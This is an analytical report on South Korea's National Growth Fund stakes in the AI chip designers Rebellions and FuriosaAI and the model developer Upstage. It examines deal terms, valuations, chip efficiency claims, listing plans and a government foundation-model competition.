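Mirae Asset led the private half of the round, and Park Hyeon-joo of Mirae co-chairs the fund's strategy committee. The committee doesn't vote on individual investments, but Mirae's investment is still weaker evidence that the price was right than an equal investment from a firm with no role in the programme would be.

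Rebellions seems to have received the money quickly. Asia Business Daily, which interviewed chief financial officer Sung Sungkyu in April, described the full 640 billion won as already paid in. Sung said a chip company's speed depends on its capital, because it has to pay for foundry services and masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of a chip. With more money, it can also reserve HBM and buy servers early. Rebellions had about 300 employees, roughly 70% of them engineers, and planned to at least double its staff.

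Sung also claimed a "K-certification" effect, in which foreign investors take the government's choice as a sign of quality. That may well help Rebellions raise money, but it doesn't show whether the chip is good. If investors rely on the government's judgement while the government points to their interest, neither adds much information about the chip.

### What the fund bought

The fund bought redeemable convertible preferred shares (RCPS), which are common in Korean venture investment. The shares begin as part of the company's capital, so Rebellions makes no monthly repayments. They are "preferred" because their holders are usually paid before ordinary shareholders when a company issues dividends or closes down, though lenders are paid before both.

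If the company does well, the holder can convert the preferred shares into ordinary ones at an agreed ratio and sell them, normally after a stock exchange listing. If it does poorly, the holder may ask the company to redeem the shares, or buy them back, at an agreed price, often the original price plus some interest. The contract sets the dates and conditions for both. The FSC does not appear to have published the conversion ratio, redemption date or redemption price for Rebellions.

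At a value of 3.4 trillion won, 250 billion buys about 7.4% of the company, and KDB's 50 billion another 1.5%. The following example assumes that the fund converts all its shares one for one and that each listing value excludes any new money raised in the listing:

| Value of Rebellions at listing | Value of the fund's shares | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8 trillion won (double) | 500 billion won | +250 billion won |
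| 3.4 trillion won (unchanged) | 250 billion won | 0 |
| 1.7 trillion won (half) | 125 billion won | −125 billion won |

New shares issued in the listing would lower the fund's percentage stake but not the value of its holding, because the company would gain the buyers' cash. Interest on the state-guaranteed bonds that financed the investment would matter more. If the rate were 3%, interest on the 250 billion won would be 7.5 billion won a year, so a listing at an unchanged value would leave the state with a small loss.

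In the worst case in the table, the fund would prefer redemption to conversion. If the contract allowed redemption after five years at the original price plus 3% a year, Rebellions would owe the fund about 290 billion won, nine times its 2025 revenue. Korean company law also allows a company to redeem such shares only out of distributable profits, and a start-up with years of losses may have none. The right to redeem therefore protects the fund best if the company becomes profitable but never lists, and offers little protection if the chip fails.

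Many Korean venture contracts also include a clause that gives investors more ordinary shares for each preferred share if the listing price is low. If Rebellions' contract has such a clause, the fund would lose less than 125 billion won in the bad case, and the founders and other ordinary shareholders would lose more.

### The Rebel100

The money is for mass-producing the Rebel100, a data-centre chip that Rebellions developed in August 2025, and designing its successor. The Rebel100 combines several chiplets, small pieces of silicon that work together as one processor.

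Chiplets make a large processor cheaper to manufacture. Suppose a foundry's process leaves one fatal defect, on average, in every 800 square millimetres of silicon. If the defects fall at random, only about 37% of chips of that size will have none. A chiplet a quarter of that size has a 78% chance of having no defects, and the manufacturer can test chiplets first and assemble only good ones. But data has to cross between chiplets, which takes time and energy, and assembly needs advanced packaging, which is in short supply.

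The chip reads its data from HBM3E, the generation of high-bandwidth memory before HBM4. Memory speed largely determines how fast a chip can generate responses when serving only a few users at once, but Rebellions' competitors can buy the same HBM3E. To compete, Rebellions has to use more of the available memory speed than a GPU does, or sell the whole product for less.

Samsung makes Rebellions' chips on its 5-nanometre and 4-nanometre processes, which are successive generations of manufacturing technology. The FSC regarded this as a benefit of the investment because the chips are both designed and made in Korea. The arrangement also ties Rebellions to Samsung's foundry business, which is much smaller than TSMC's.

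In March, Rebellions aimed to expand mass production of the Rebel100 by July. In mid-September the chip had still not launched, and the company planned to launch it in the second half of the year, according to *정수기부터 英 AI 인프라까지…K-팹리스, 실제 공급 늘린다* (권, 2026). A delay of a few months is ordinary for a new chip, but it means that customers had hardly used the product that the fund's investment was meant to support when the company began preparing its listing.

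### Customers and revenue

The best evidence of commercial use comes from Atom-Max, an older Rebellions chip. SK Telecom first used it in December 2025, in a phone assistant feature that analyses calls to work out how the speakers know each other. By September 2026, Rebellions' chips were running parts of four services: one-line summaries of phone calls, speech synthesis, notes and searches for customer-service staff, and detection of scam text messages. Together they handled about 14 million tasks and more than 4 billion tokens a day, according to company figures in *리벨리온 AI칩, SKT 서비스 4곳에 확대…하루 1400만건 처리* (권, 2026).

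These numbers show that the chips are reliable enough for services with many users, but the workload is modest. Four billion tokens a day is about 46,000 a second, and each task takes fewer than 300 tokens on average. Yuan and Long estimated that running DeepSeek-R1 on a large GPU cluster costs $0.26 per million tokens. At that rate, four billion tokens a day would cost about $1,000. The comparison is rough because SK Telecom's models and tasks are different.

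The figures also measure only how much work the chips do. Assessing their efficiency would require knowing how many chips SK Telecom uses, how much power they draw, and how GPUs perform with the same models and number of users. SK Telecom uses NPUs for the tasks they can handle and GPUs for the rest.

In a July demonstration, Rebellions' servers ran an SK Telecom model with 500 billion parameters, as Edaily's *리벨리온, 국산 NPU로 SKT 500B AI 모델 구동 성공…“AI 인프라 효율성 입증* (2026) reported. At two bytes each, the weights of a model of that size take up 1,000 gigabytes, so the servers had to divide it among many chips and pass results between them. This is an achievement for a start-up's hardware and software, but it is weaker evidence for the company's claim of efficiency, since a system can run a very large model slowly or at great expense.

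SK Telecom belongs to a group that owns part of Rebellions, and KT, another customer, is also a shareholder. Their orders give Rebellions useful experience, but orders from a buyer with no stake in it would be better evidence that its chips are competitive. A British project could provide such evidence. In August Rebellions joined with the computing company Callosum to put more than 100 racks of NPUs into a research cluster that the British government supports. Kwon described the work as under way in September. In the United Arab Emirates, a Korean company uses the older Atom chip to analyse images from robots that clean water.

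Rebellions is also trying to make it easier for customers to switch from Nvidia's software. In June it bought SqueezeBits, which makes AI inference software.

Rebellions had revenue of 32 billion won in 2025, ten times that of 2023. Investors valued it at more than 100 times its 2025 revenue because of the sales they expect from the Rebel100 and later products. The company is almost certainly losing money, since revenue of little more than 100 million won per employee has to cover salaries, Samsung's manufacturing charges and the cost of developing the next chip.

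### Waiting to list

As a direct investor, the fund can wait for years, but it eventually has to sell its shares to repay its bonds. A 7.4% stake in an unlisted company is hard to sell because each buyer would have to negotiate a price, and few could afford several hundred billion won. A listing creates a public price and lets the fund sell its shares gradually on the market.

Sung said in April that Rebellions had planned to list right away, but that the new investment allowed it to grow first. In July, Park told Reuters that the listing would come in the first or second quarter of 2027, depending on the market, and that the company would have its paperwork ready by the end of 2026. *리벨리온, 내년 상반기 코스피 상장 추진⋯美 ADR도 검토* (황, 2026) reports that Park prioritized a Korean listing and that the company might later sell American depositary receipts, which let investors trade a foreign company's shares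 in the United States.

*AI 반도체 유니콘… 상장 속도 늦춘다* (박, 2026) reported later that month that Rebellions was aiming for the Kospi, the main Korean stock market, and would apply for the exchange's preliminary review by the end of the year. The delay was for commercial reasons. Private investors had valued Korea's AI chip companies in trillions of won while their sales were in the tens of billions or less, and stock market investors might not accept those values until they saw more customers and better results. At 20 times annual revenue, an arbitrary but generous multiple, Rebellions would need revenue of 170 billion won to be worth 3.4 trillion, more than five times its 2025 revenue.

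A legal dispute complicated the preparations. Three people from Dnotitia, a company started by Sapeon's former chief technology officer, are on trial accused of taking chip designs and source code from Sapeon before the merger. Korea Investment & Securities, one of the firms managing Rebellions' listing, had also agreed to manage Dnotitia's. 전 (2026) reported in August, in *리벨리온, '초기 투자사' KB증권과 IPO 완주한다…한투는 결별*, that Rebellions had replaced Korea Investment & Securities with KB Securities, an early investor, because listing managers see a company's technology and business plans. An industry source told 전 that regulators had become more conservative about new listings and that Rebellions preferred to be cautious rather than rush.

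The weak market gave Rebellions further reason to delay its listing. 이 (2026) reports in *IPO 시장 4분기 '기지개'…AI·로봇 앞세워 22곳 상장 채비* that fewer than half as many companies listed in Korea in the first three quarters of 2026 as in the previous year, although 22 more hoped to list by the end of December. In late November Gordon described investors as sceptical of AI stocks and pointed to a series of data-centre companies that had shelved their listings. The fund can wait out a bad market more easily than most shareholders because it has up to 20 years, but Rebellions has less time if it needs the proceeds to finance its next chip.

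The fund could also exit if a larger company bought Rebellions. In August Park met Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, in California, which led to speculation about an investment or takeover. 권 (2026), in *[사이드B] '엔비디아 대항마' 리벨리온, 젠슨 황 손잡나…GPU+NPU 협력 주목*, explained that a foreign buyer would need the trade ministry's approval if the government classes Rebellions' technology as nationally strategic. A sale to Nvidia would also be awkward because the fund invested to create a rival to it. Redemption requires profits and a foreign takeover may require permission, so a Korean listing is by far the most likely exit.

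For now, the two companies have chosen to cooperate instead. On 9 November they presented a memorandum of understanding to develop a system combining GPUs and NPUs for Korean sovereign AI, according to 곽 (2026), in *[포토] 발표하는 박성현 리벨리온 공동창업자 겸 CEO*. The GPUs could do the heaviest calculations and the NPUs part of the inference. Nvidia already has something similar, having licensed technology from Groq and presented a Groq inference chip alongside its newest GPUs in March. The memorandum could help Rebellions reach foreign data centres, but Rebellions has no comparable partner if the cooperation fails, while Nvidia would still have Groq's technology.

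### Is a sovereign chip worth paying more for?

Gordon called Rebellions perhaps the clearest test of whether sovereign AI can produce more than an "expensive also-ran". A government that insists on domestic technology may end up with less capable or less efficient chips than its companies could import. The difference would matter especially in inference, where an operator pays for every answer. Rakesh Kumar, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told Gordon that inference is so cost-sensitive that a $2 price difference could decide which AI company a customer chooses.

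Park answers that Rebellions competes on efficiency, not raw power. "From the hardware side, we claim only one metric," he told Gordon: "Tokens per second, per dollar, per watt." The measure divides a chip's speed by its price and its power use, so a slower chip can score higher if its price and power use are low enough.

Park's measure can also exaggerate the savings. A chip that costs $30,000, draws 700 watts and runs continuously for four years would use about $2,900 of electricity at 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, for a total cost of $32,900. Halving either its power use or its price, with speed unchanged, would double its score. But halving the power use would make each token only about 4% cheaper, compared with 46% for halving the price. The purchase price therefore matters far more, except where a data centre can't get a bigger electricity connection. Lower power use is worth more there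 because it lets the operator install more chips.

State support can also make the price misleading. If patient public money lets Rebellions sell chips for less than they cost to develop and make, the chips look efficient to customers while the state and other shareholders cover the difference. A fair comparison between an NPU and a GPU would use the full cost and test both chips with the same model, text length and number of users. A test with a single user could favour an NPU that would lose in a busy data centre, where GPUs are most cost-effective.

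Even a somewhat more expensive chip might be worth having as insurance against a cut in foreign supply. To judge this, it helps to ask, as the economist Tera Allas does in *AI and sovereignty* (2026), in which parts of AI, and for which uses, sovereignty is worth its price. Allas argues that countries usually have more alternatives than people in the debate assume, and cites a McKinsey Global Institute finding that other supplier countries exist for three-quarters of trade that is concentrated in a few suppliers. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) similarly concludes that managing the risks of dependence works better than building every layer of AI from scratch.

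The case for funding a Korean chip as insurance against US export restrictions is mixed. A ban on new GPU exports would not disable the GPUs Korea already has, and Nvidia's need for Korean HBM gives Korea some bargaining power. A domestic chip would also not make Korea fully independent, because Samsung's factories rely on Dutch and American equipment. However, almost all the most advanced GPUs come from American companies, so buying from AMD as well as Nvidia protects Korea against one company's prices or shortages but not against US restrictions. Korean NPUs would be most valuable for services that must not be interrupted and that use models the chips already run well, which is a smaller market than the phrase "Korean Nvidia" implies. The insurance would be cheap if it cost no more than the fund's 250 billion won, but expensive if public bodies then had to buy inferior chips for years to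 keep the company alive.

At a parliamentary debate on 10 September, Park said that proving the chips in real use mattered most. He proposed that the national AI computing centre and other public projects compare the performance of AI accelerators instead of writing their tenders around the specifications of foreign GPUs. *엔비디아 독주 뚫으려면 국내서 먼저 써야"…K-팹리스, NPU 수출 지원 호소* (권, 2026) reported similar appeals from other chip designers. Park has an interest in the change, but his request is reasonable as long as the buyers publish the results and remain free to choose the GPU.

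## FuriosaAI and the rival chip designers

On 28 May 2026, two months after backing Rebellions, the National Growth Fund's committee approved an investment in FuriosaAI, a rival designer of data-centre NPUs. State money made up half of the 800 billion won financing round. According to Digital Today's *National Growth Fund bets 800 billion won on FuriosaAI*, the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund would supply 370 billion won and KDB 30 billion, while FuriosaAI would raise the other 400 billion from private investors. Most headlines, including Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund to Directly Invest 800 Billion Won in FuriosaAI*, gave the total for the round as the fund's own investment.

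An FSC official added to the confusion by also referring to "a direct investment of approximately 800 billion won". The error distorts comparisons between companies. *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅* (유, 2026) listed 800 billion won for FuriosaAI next to 250 billion won for Rebellions, which makes FuriosaAI's investment look more than three times as large. It was about one and a half times as large, counting only the fund's own money.

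FuriosaAI had begun mass production in January but was not yet selling in volume, so it had to pay for manufacturing well before customers paid for the chips. The FSC said it wanted to prevent a funding shortage during that period.

### Five months from approval to closing

Rebellions announced the close of its round five days after the fund's approval, but FuriosaAI took much longer. In July 박 reported that investors would finish paying in early August, but the company did not announce the close until 29 October. *퓨리오사AI, 8200억 시리즈D 투자유치…기업가치 3.8조* (전, 2026) reported that FuriosaAI raised 820 billion won ($620 million) at a post-money valuation of about 3.8 trillion won ($2.9 billion), and that the round had far exceeded its original target. That fits KoreaTechDesk's earlier report of a plan to raise up to 700 billion won, but the total was only slightly more than the round the fund approved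 in May.

The company's announcement, published in Design & Reuse's *FuriosaAI Secures $620 Million Series D*, allows the following breakdown:

| Investors | Amount |
|---|---|
| National Growth Fund | $280 million |
| KDB | $22 million |
| Other existing shareholders | $103 million |
| Foreign investors | $110 million |
| United Asset Management Company (UAMCO), a Korean asset manager | $30 million |
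| Remainder, including the Export-Import Bank of Korea and Hanwha Asset Management | $75 million |

Infinitum, an American investment firm, put in more than any other foreign investor. It had previously invested in Groq, so it knew the market for inference chips. Other foreign investors included Jericho Capital and Worldline Capital, both American, Cisco Investments, NeoFort Holding of Abu Dhabi and QUDA Capital Partners of Singapore. QUDA's founder, Charlie Foo, is a former Nvidia executive but also FuriosaAI's principal adviser, so QUDA's investment is weaker evidence of outside confidence.

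The fund and KDB supplied 400 billion won of the 820 billion won round, or 49%. The other investors included the state-owned Export-Import Bank, which had never invested directly in a start-up, and KDB Capital, which KDB owns. If those two together invested more than 10 billion won, state institutions supplied more than half of the round.

### Meta's offer

June Paik, who had worked at Samsung Electronics and the American chip company AMD, founded FuriosaAI in 2017. By early 2025 it had raised only about $115 million, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta's $800m offer turned down by AI chip start-up FuriosaAI*. Meta, the owner of Facebook, offered $800 million (about 1.2 trillion won) for the whole company to strengthen its own chip development.

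FuriosaAI rejected Meta's $800 million takeover offer in March 2025. According to Yadav (2025), in *Meta's $800M Offer To Chip Startup Was Rejected*, the two sides disagreed about business strategy and organisation after a purchase, not about the price. FuriosaAI planned instead to raise money and eventually list its shares, MT Newswires reported in *Meta Platforms' Proposed $800 Million Takeover Offer Reportedly Rejected by FuriosaAI* (2025).

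After FuriosaAI refused Meta's offer, its next round, in the summer of 2025, raised 170 billion won at a pre-money valuation of 830 billion won, almost a third less than Meta had offered, Wowtale (2025) reported. For the 2026 round, Financial News' *Government to Foster 'National AI Champions'* (2026) cites a KB Securities estimate that put the pre-money valuation at about 3 trillion won, or two and a half times Meta's offer.

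FuriosaAI's value roughly quadrupled between the two rounds, but part of that increase was cash from the new investors. The 2025 round valued the company at 1 trillion won, including the money invested, and a share bought then had about tripled in value by the second round.

### Whether the state led or followed

Private interest in FuriosaAI came before the fund's decision. Meta made its offer nine months before the fund's launch, and FuriosaAI was seeking money for mass production in January 2026. By April it had confirmed about 400 billion won of demand from private investors in Korea, according to Asia Business Daily's *300 Billion to Be Injected*. The fund had not yet decided, and it considers only companies that have already found enough private capital.

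But public money had also helped keep FuriosaAI going for years before the private investors of 2026 joined. KDB had been a major investor since the company's Series A, its first large round, and a fund created under the New Deal Fund programme invested 14 billion won in 2021. In the 2025 round, KDB, the state-controlled Industrial Bank of Korea and two of that bank's affiliates supplied 51 billion of the 170 billion won.

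Investors also had good reason to expect more public money. The fund had just invested in Rebellions, and a source in the financial sector told Asia Business Daily that the fund and KDB were considering providing nearly half of FuriosaAI's funding round. Investors may commit more readily if they expect the state to match private money.

State money probably made the most difference to the size of the round. FuriosaAI had previously raised about 340 billion won in total, according to KB Securities, less than the fund alone invested this time. Without the fund and KDB, it would have received 420 billion won if everyone else had still invested. That would have been by far its largest round, but perhaps too little to double production and develop a new chip at the same time. The fund therefore seems to have enlarged an investment that private investors already wanted to make. It would have to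 relax its rule that private money comes first to find out whether it can rescue a good company that private investors have overlooked.

### How the RNGD chip reuses data

FuriosaAI's current product is its second chip, RNGD (pronounced "renegade"). The chip is designed around an operation called tensor contraction. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. A list has one dimension and a table has two. The data in a language model often has more, such as one for the user, one for the position in the text and one for the features of each token.

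To contract two tensors, a chip multiplies matching entries and adds up the results along a dimension that the tensors share. With two tables, A and B, this is ordinary matrix multiplication:

C(i, k) = sum over j of A(i, j) × B(j, k)

When a chip multiplies matrix A by matrix B, it uses each number in A once for every column of B. If B has 100 columns, a chip with room to store the number near its arithmetic circuits can fetch it once and use it 100 times. Without that room, the chip has to fetch the number repeatedly, and moving data takes far more energy than multiplying it.

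Peddie (2026) explains in *FuriosaAI raises $620 million for RNGD* that GPUs and many other AI chips cut this work into two-dimensional blocks of fixed size. Cutting up a tensor with more dimensions can mean rearranging the data, or storing intermediate results and reading them back. RNGD instead treats the whole contraction as its basic unit of work. The compiler, which translates a model into instructions for the chip, plans the order of operations in advance, and the chip's circuits can be rearranged to suit that order. FuriosaAI says this reduces the movement of intermediate data and the energy this takes.

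The drawback is that the chip's speed depends heavily on the compiler. If the compiler makes a bad plan for running a new type of model, the hardware can't correct it during the run. Developers don't have to rewrite everything, though, because they can bring models written in PyTorch and use a substitute for vLLM, a popular program for running language models.

ServerNews' *Южнокорейский разработчик ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI привлёк $620 млн при оценке $2,9 млрд* (2026) reports that RNGD has 48 gigabytes of HBM3 memory, which delivers up to 1,500 gigabytes a second, and 256 megabytes of on-chip memory that is 256 times as fast. Reusing data in the on-chip memory therefore saves a lot of time, but that memory can hold less than 2% of the 16 gigabytes of weights in Llama 3 8B.

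This limits what the design can do for a single user, because generating one token uses each weight only once. RNGD still has to fetch all 16 gigabytes of weights for each token, which takes at least 10.7 milliseconds, compared with nearly 5 on Nvidia's H100. Tensor contraction helps more when the chip processes a long prompt or serves many users at once, which are also the tasks GPUs do best.

RNGD also uses less power. The card draws 180 watts, while the H100 version with the fastest memory draws up to 700. For each watt, RNGD can read about 8.3 gigabytes a second from its HBM, compared with about 4.8 for that H100. If both chips came equally close to their peak speeds, RNGD could fetch about 1.7 times as much weight data per joule, even without clever reuse of data.

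### The tests against GPUs

The best-known comparison comes from LG AI Research, the LG group's AI laboratory, which runs its EXAONE language models on RNGD. FuriosaAI announced in 2025 that the laboratory had adopted the chip after measuring 2.25 times better performance per watt than with GPUs. A customer's test deserves more weight than a manufacturer's, especially when the customer then adopts the product. The result is also plausible given the two chips' ratings.

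How impressive that margin is depends on the GPU, which Verdict describes only as traditional, and on the batch size, the number of requests a chip handles at once. Beating a GPU from 2020 by that much would mean far less than beating one from 2025. The batch size could matter even more, because a test with few users could make any GPU look inefficient.

FuriosaAI earlier claimed that RNGD offered three times the H100's performance per watt. Data Center Dynamics listed the power ratings at the time as 150 watts for RNGD and 350 for the H100. The H100 figure matches a lower-power version of Nvidia's card with slower memory. FuriosaAI has since raised RNGD's rating to 180 watts. If the speed stayed the same and the original claim used the rated power, the advantage would fall from 3 to 2.5 times.

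In October 2026 FuriosaAI compared RNGD with a newer Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 6000, and said RNGD matched its throughput and served twice as many users per kilowatt. Peddie pointed out that the company had not named the model, batch size, numerical precision or response time, and advised buyers to treat the figures as the seller's claims until someone else tested them. The RTX Pro 6000 is a card for workstations and general-purpose servers and has no HBM, so matching it would not put RNGD level with the GPUs in Nvidia's largest AI systems.

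FuriosaAI also compares the power use of whole servers. Its server holds eight RNGD cards and draws about 3 kilowatts, while Nvidia's DGX H100, which holds eight H100s, can draw more than 10 kilowatts. A standard 15-kilowatt rack can therefore power five of FuriosaAI's servers but only one of Nvidia's, according to TechRadar's *Korean startup backed by LG unveils AI server*.

RNGD's performance advantage is smaller than five to one, because each H100 does more work than an RNGD. Memory speed limits many inference tasks, and five RNGD servers can read a peak of 60,000 gigabytes a second, 2.2 times the 26,800 of one DGX H100. That gap is partly due to the single Nvidia server leaving a third of the rack's power unused. Per kilowatt, RNGD's advantage is closer to 1.5 times. The eight cards use less than half of the RNGD server's power, and processors, fans and other parts use the rest, so a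 more efficient chip improves the whole server's efficiency by a smaller proportion.

The server can still be useful where a building's electricity and cooling are fixed. It uses ordinary air cooling, according to *퓨리오사AI, 싱가포르 법인 설립…RNGD 아태 공략 본격화* (권, 2026), so an operator can install it without adding liquid-cooling pipes. All the H100 comparisons will also date quickly, because Nvidia has since released faster GPUs.

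### Production, customers and revenue

FuriosaAI expects to make 20,000 RNGD cards in 2026 and more than 40,000 in 2027. It started with a batch of 4,000. KoreaTechDesk reported output of about 1,000 chips a month and a plan to reach 2,000 to 3,000 by the end of the year. At 1,000 a month, the company would have made only 12,000 in a year, so the 2026 target depended on a rapid increase. In late October the company still expected to meet it.

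RNGD's Korean customers include LG AI Research and Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's computing services company. In August Samsung SDS began renting out RNGD chips through its cloud, as ServerNews' *Samsung запустила в Южной Корее NPUaaS на базе ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI RNGD* (2026) reported. Upstage, a model developer that the fund also backs, uses RNGD chips to summarise search results on the web portal Daum. FuriosaAI did not name LG or Samsung among its investors in the 2026 round, so their use of RNGD is better evidence of commercial demand than Rebellions' sales to its own shareholders.

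FuriosaAI is also looking for customers abroad. In August it agreed to supply 8,800 cards, 44% of its planned 2026 production, for an AI data centre in Stockholm. In September it placed servers in a Lisbon data centre owned by the American company Equinix to attract European customers who want sovereign AI, according to 권 (2026), in *[AI프리즘] 에퀴닉스·퓨리오사AI, 유럽 소버린 AI 노린다*. The Stockholm order matters much more because the Lisbon servers only give potential customers a place to use the chip.

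박 gave FuriosaAI's 2025 revenue as 5.7 billion won, less than a fifth of Rebellions' 32 billion. The October valuation is about 670 times FuriosaAI's 2025 revenue. Tae Yoon-seon, an analyst at KB Securities, said in June that FuriosaAI's revenue remained modest and the company was still losing money.

The planned production could change this quickly. At 20 times annual revenue, the same generous multiple applied earlier to Rebellions, FuriosaAI would need sales of 190 billion won to justify its valuation. If it sold 40,000 cards in 2027, it would need an average of only 4.75 million won per card, or about $3,600, which is low for a data-centre card. The greater danger is that FuriosaAI makes the cards but can't find enough buyers. In January it was considering a listing as early as 2027, but by July it was aiming for the second half of 2028. The later date gives it time to show real sales,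 but the fund would have to wait longer for a chance to sell its shares.

Part of the new money will pay for a third chip, code-named Stork, which FuriosaAI is developing with the American company Broadcom. It will use a 2-nanometre process, several generations ahead of RNGD's 5-nanometre one, and HBM4 or its faster successor HBM4E. ZDNet Korea reported in September that Stork would have 12 stacks of HBM, compared with two in RNGD. The extra memory should address RNGD's main weakness, but memory is already in short supply, and the memory maker Micron expects the shortage to tighten into 2028 (Dina, 2026, *FuriosaAI Series D*). FuriosaAI says it has secured enough memory for its RNGD cards in 2027, but Stork will need a much larger supply.

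### A Korean chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes RNGD in Taiwan. This is a sensible commercial choice, which Nvidia has also made, but it weakens the case for RNGD as a domestic product. If a conflict or natural disaster stopped production in Taiwan, Korea would lose its supply of RNGD along with most of its supply of GPUs.

When the fund invested in Rebellions, the FSC cited manufacture by Samsung as one of the benefits. For FuriosaAI, an FSC official emphasised the company's strength in design. Korea gains engineers, software and intellectual property from that design work, and it can supply the HBM. But a large part of the investment will go to foreign suppliers. The work with Broadcom alone is reportedly worth more than 200 billion won, about a quarter of the round.

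FuriosaAI therefore offers some protection against Nvidia's prices and shortages, but little against disruption in Taiwan. American export controls could also affect it, depending on how much of Stork relies on Broadcom's technology. Moving to Samsung's foundry would reduce the Taiwan risk, but redesigning a chip for another manufacturer's process is slow and expensive.

### DeepX, Mobilint and HyperAccel

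The other three companies at the March meeting have received much less from the programme, at least directly. In June, Financial News described FuriosaAI as the third company to receive a direct investment, after Rebellions and Upstage. The fund does not appear to have since announced one in DeepX, Mobilint or HyperAccel, although private managers of its indirect investments could still choose them.

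DeepX is the closest in size to the two leaders. In July it was raising 300 to 350 billion won and hoped to finish by the end of September. 박 gave its valuation as about 2.85 trillion won, more than 800 times its 2025 revenue of 3.3 billion won. The round would roughly match the 350 billion won that Rebellions raised in its last main round before the fund invested. If DeepX completes it, that would show that a designer can attract large sums without being one of the fund's first choices.

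Mobilint and HyperAccel face a harder problem because the fund wants private investors to commit money first, and those investors want to see customers or some sign of official support. A company with neither may stay too small to qualify. HyperAccel also has to compete for engineers, memory and customers with two other designers of data-centre chips that have just received 700 billion won from the fund and KDB.

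### One champion or several

The fund's investment in FuriosaAI is hard to reconcile with current policy being what Rebellions' chief executive, Park Sung-hyun, described, with the government wanting one champion. The science ministry's December 2025 strategy called for five AI chip unicorns, and in April 2026 the market expected direct investments in three or four more companies after Rebellions. Park may have been describing an earlier stage, such as the 2024 merger with Sapeon, when the aim was to combine two Korean designers.

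The order of the investments is also weak evidence of which company the state prefers. A financial industry source told Asia Business Daily that Rebellions came first mainly because its funding round finished earlier, not because its technology was better.

There is a good economic argument for a single champion. Designing a chip and writing its software cost about the same whether a company sells a thousand cards or a million. Two Korean companies must each pay those costs, compete for the same few compiler engineers, and place smaller orders for memory. Nvidia spreads its costs over far more chips than the two sell together.

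The argument for funding several companies is that nobody knows which design will succeed. If two designers each have an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51%. Giving all the money to one would be better only if the extra money raised its chance above 51%. Rebellions and FuriosaAI share some risks, such as a memory shortage or a much better chip from Nvidia, so funding the second adds less protection than it would if their chances were independent. But they have made different technical choices and use different foundries, so one could survive a problem that ruins the other.

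Backing both Rebellions and FuriosaAI looks reasonable while each has so few sales, but duplication will cost more as they move to more expensive chips. It will be harder for the state to stop supporting one of them than it was to start. Through the fund alone, the state is due to own roughly 7% of Rebellions and 10% of FuriosaAI, and it also influences which chips public bodies buy. Dividing those orders evenly would protect both investments, but buying the better chip may mean letting one company fail.

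## Upstage and the attempt to build a Korean AI model

On 14 April 2026 the Financial Services Commission included sovereign AI in its second batch of megaprojects. On 30 April the National Growth Fund's committee approved an investment in Upstage, a company founded in 2020 that develops language models for businesses and government agencies. Chip designers need customers that run large AI models. According to DigitalToday, the government wants a domestic supply chain for chips, models and services.

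Upstage already uses some of FuriosaAI's chips, and a Korean developer has more reason than an American one to adapt its models to Korean hardware. 유 pointed out that Rebellions, Upstage and FuriosaAI all supply technology that other companies use to build services. Upstage fits that description less well than the two chip designers because it also wants to buy a web portal.

Financial News' *National Growth Fund’s Second Round* (2026) reported that the state planned to buy shares to finance model development and to use infrastructure finance for data centres. It put the second batch at about 10 trillion won. That sum covers all six megaprojects, including vaccines and display factories, so it is not the 10 trillion won promised for AI and semiconductors in March.

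### The fund's 100 billion won

The 560 billion won usually cited for the Upstage investment is again the total for the whole financing round. The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Invests 560 Billion Won in 'Sovereign AI' Firm Upstage* lists 100 billion won from the Advanced Strategic Industry Fund, 30 billion from KDB and 430 billion from private investors. State money therefore made up 23% of the round, compared with nearly half for Rebellions and FuriosaAI.

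DigitalToday described the fund as leading the round, but private investors seem to have moved first. Choo (2026) reports in *Korea's National Growth Fund Bets KRW 560 Billion on AI Startup Upstage* that Upstage had closed the first part of the round earlier in April. Choo also put Upstage's total fundraising since its founding at about 400 billion won in early May. At least 160 billion of the 560 billion had therefore not yet been raised when the FSC announced the approval.

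Investors agreed on a pre-money valuation of about 1.3 trillion won. If the whole 560 billion won was invested at that price, the post-money valuation would be 1.86 trillion won, and the fund would own about 5.4% of Upstage and KDB another 1.6%. The FSC does not appear to have announced whether the fund will hold ordinary shares or redeemable convertible shares like those it bought in Rebellions.

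DigitalToday reported that Upstage aimed to list on the Kospi in the second half of 2026 at a valuation of up to 5 trillion won. At 5 trillion won, the fund's shares would be worth about 270 billion won. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Upstage Hires KB Securities, Mirae for Korea IPO* (2025) had given the first half of 2027 as the latest date for the listing. Mirae Asset has ties to the fund, which also complicate its investment in Rebellions, and it has a further interest in Upstage's listing because its securities arm is helping to manage it.

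Upstage planned to spend the money on its products for businesses and on Solar, its family of language models. It was also considering buying AXZ, which operates the portal Daum, and had begun examining the company's accounts. Daum holds 30 years of news, blogs and forum posts, which Upstage wanted to use to train a model that is especially good at Korean.

### The competition for a national model

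In June 2025, before the fund existed, the science ministry started a competition to build a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model that companies can adapt to many uses. Koreans call the project Dokpamo, short for its Korean name. The ministry lends the teams GPUs and gives them data, then tests their models and eliminates teams in stages. The blogger naakjii put the budget at 157.6 billion won for GPUs and 62.8 billion won for data.

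The ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, a subsidiary of the game company NCSoft. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. It ruled that Naver's model was not independent because part of it used weights from Qwen, a Chinese model. Motif Technologies, another start-up, then joined through an extra call for entrants, according to *독파모 2차도 이변 없었다···LG·SKT·업스테이지 생존* (정, 2026).

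Motif did not last long. On 18 August the ministry announced that it had lost the second round, and nine days later, at Motif's request and with the other teams' consent, it published every team's scores. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, gave them as follows:

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
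| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

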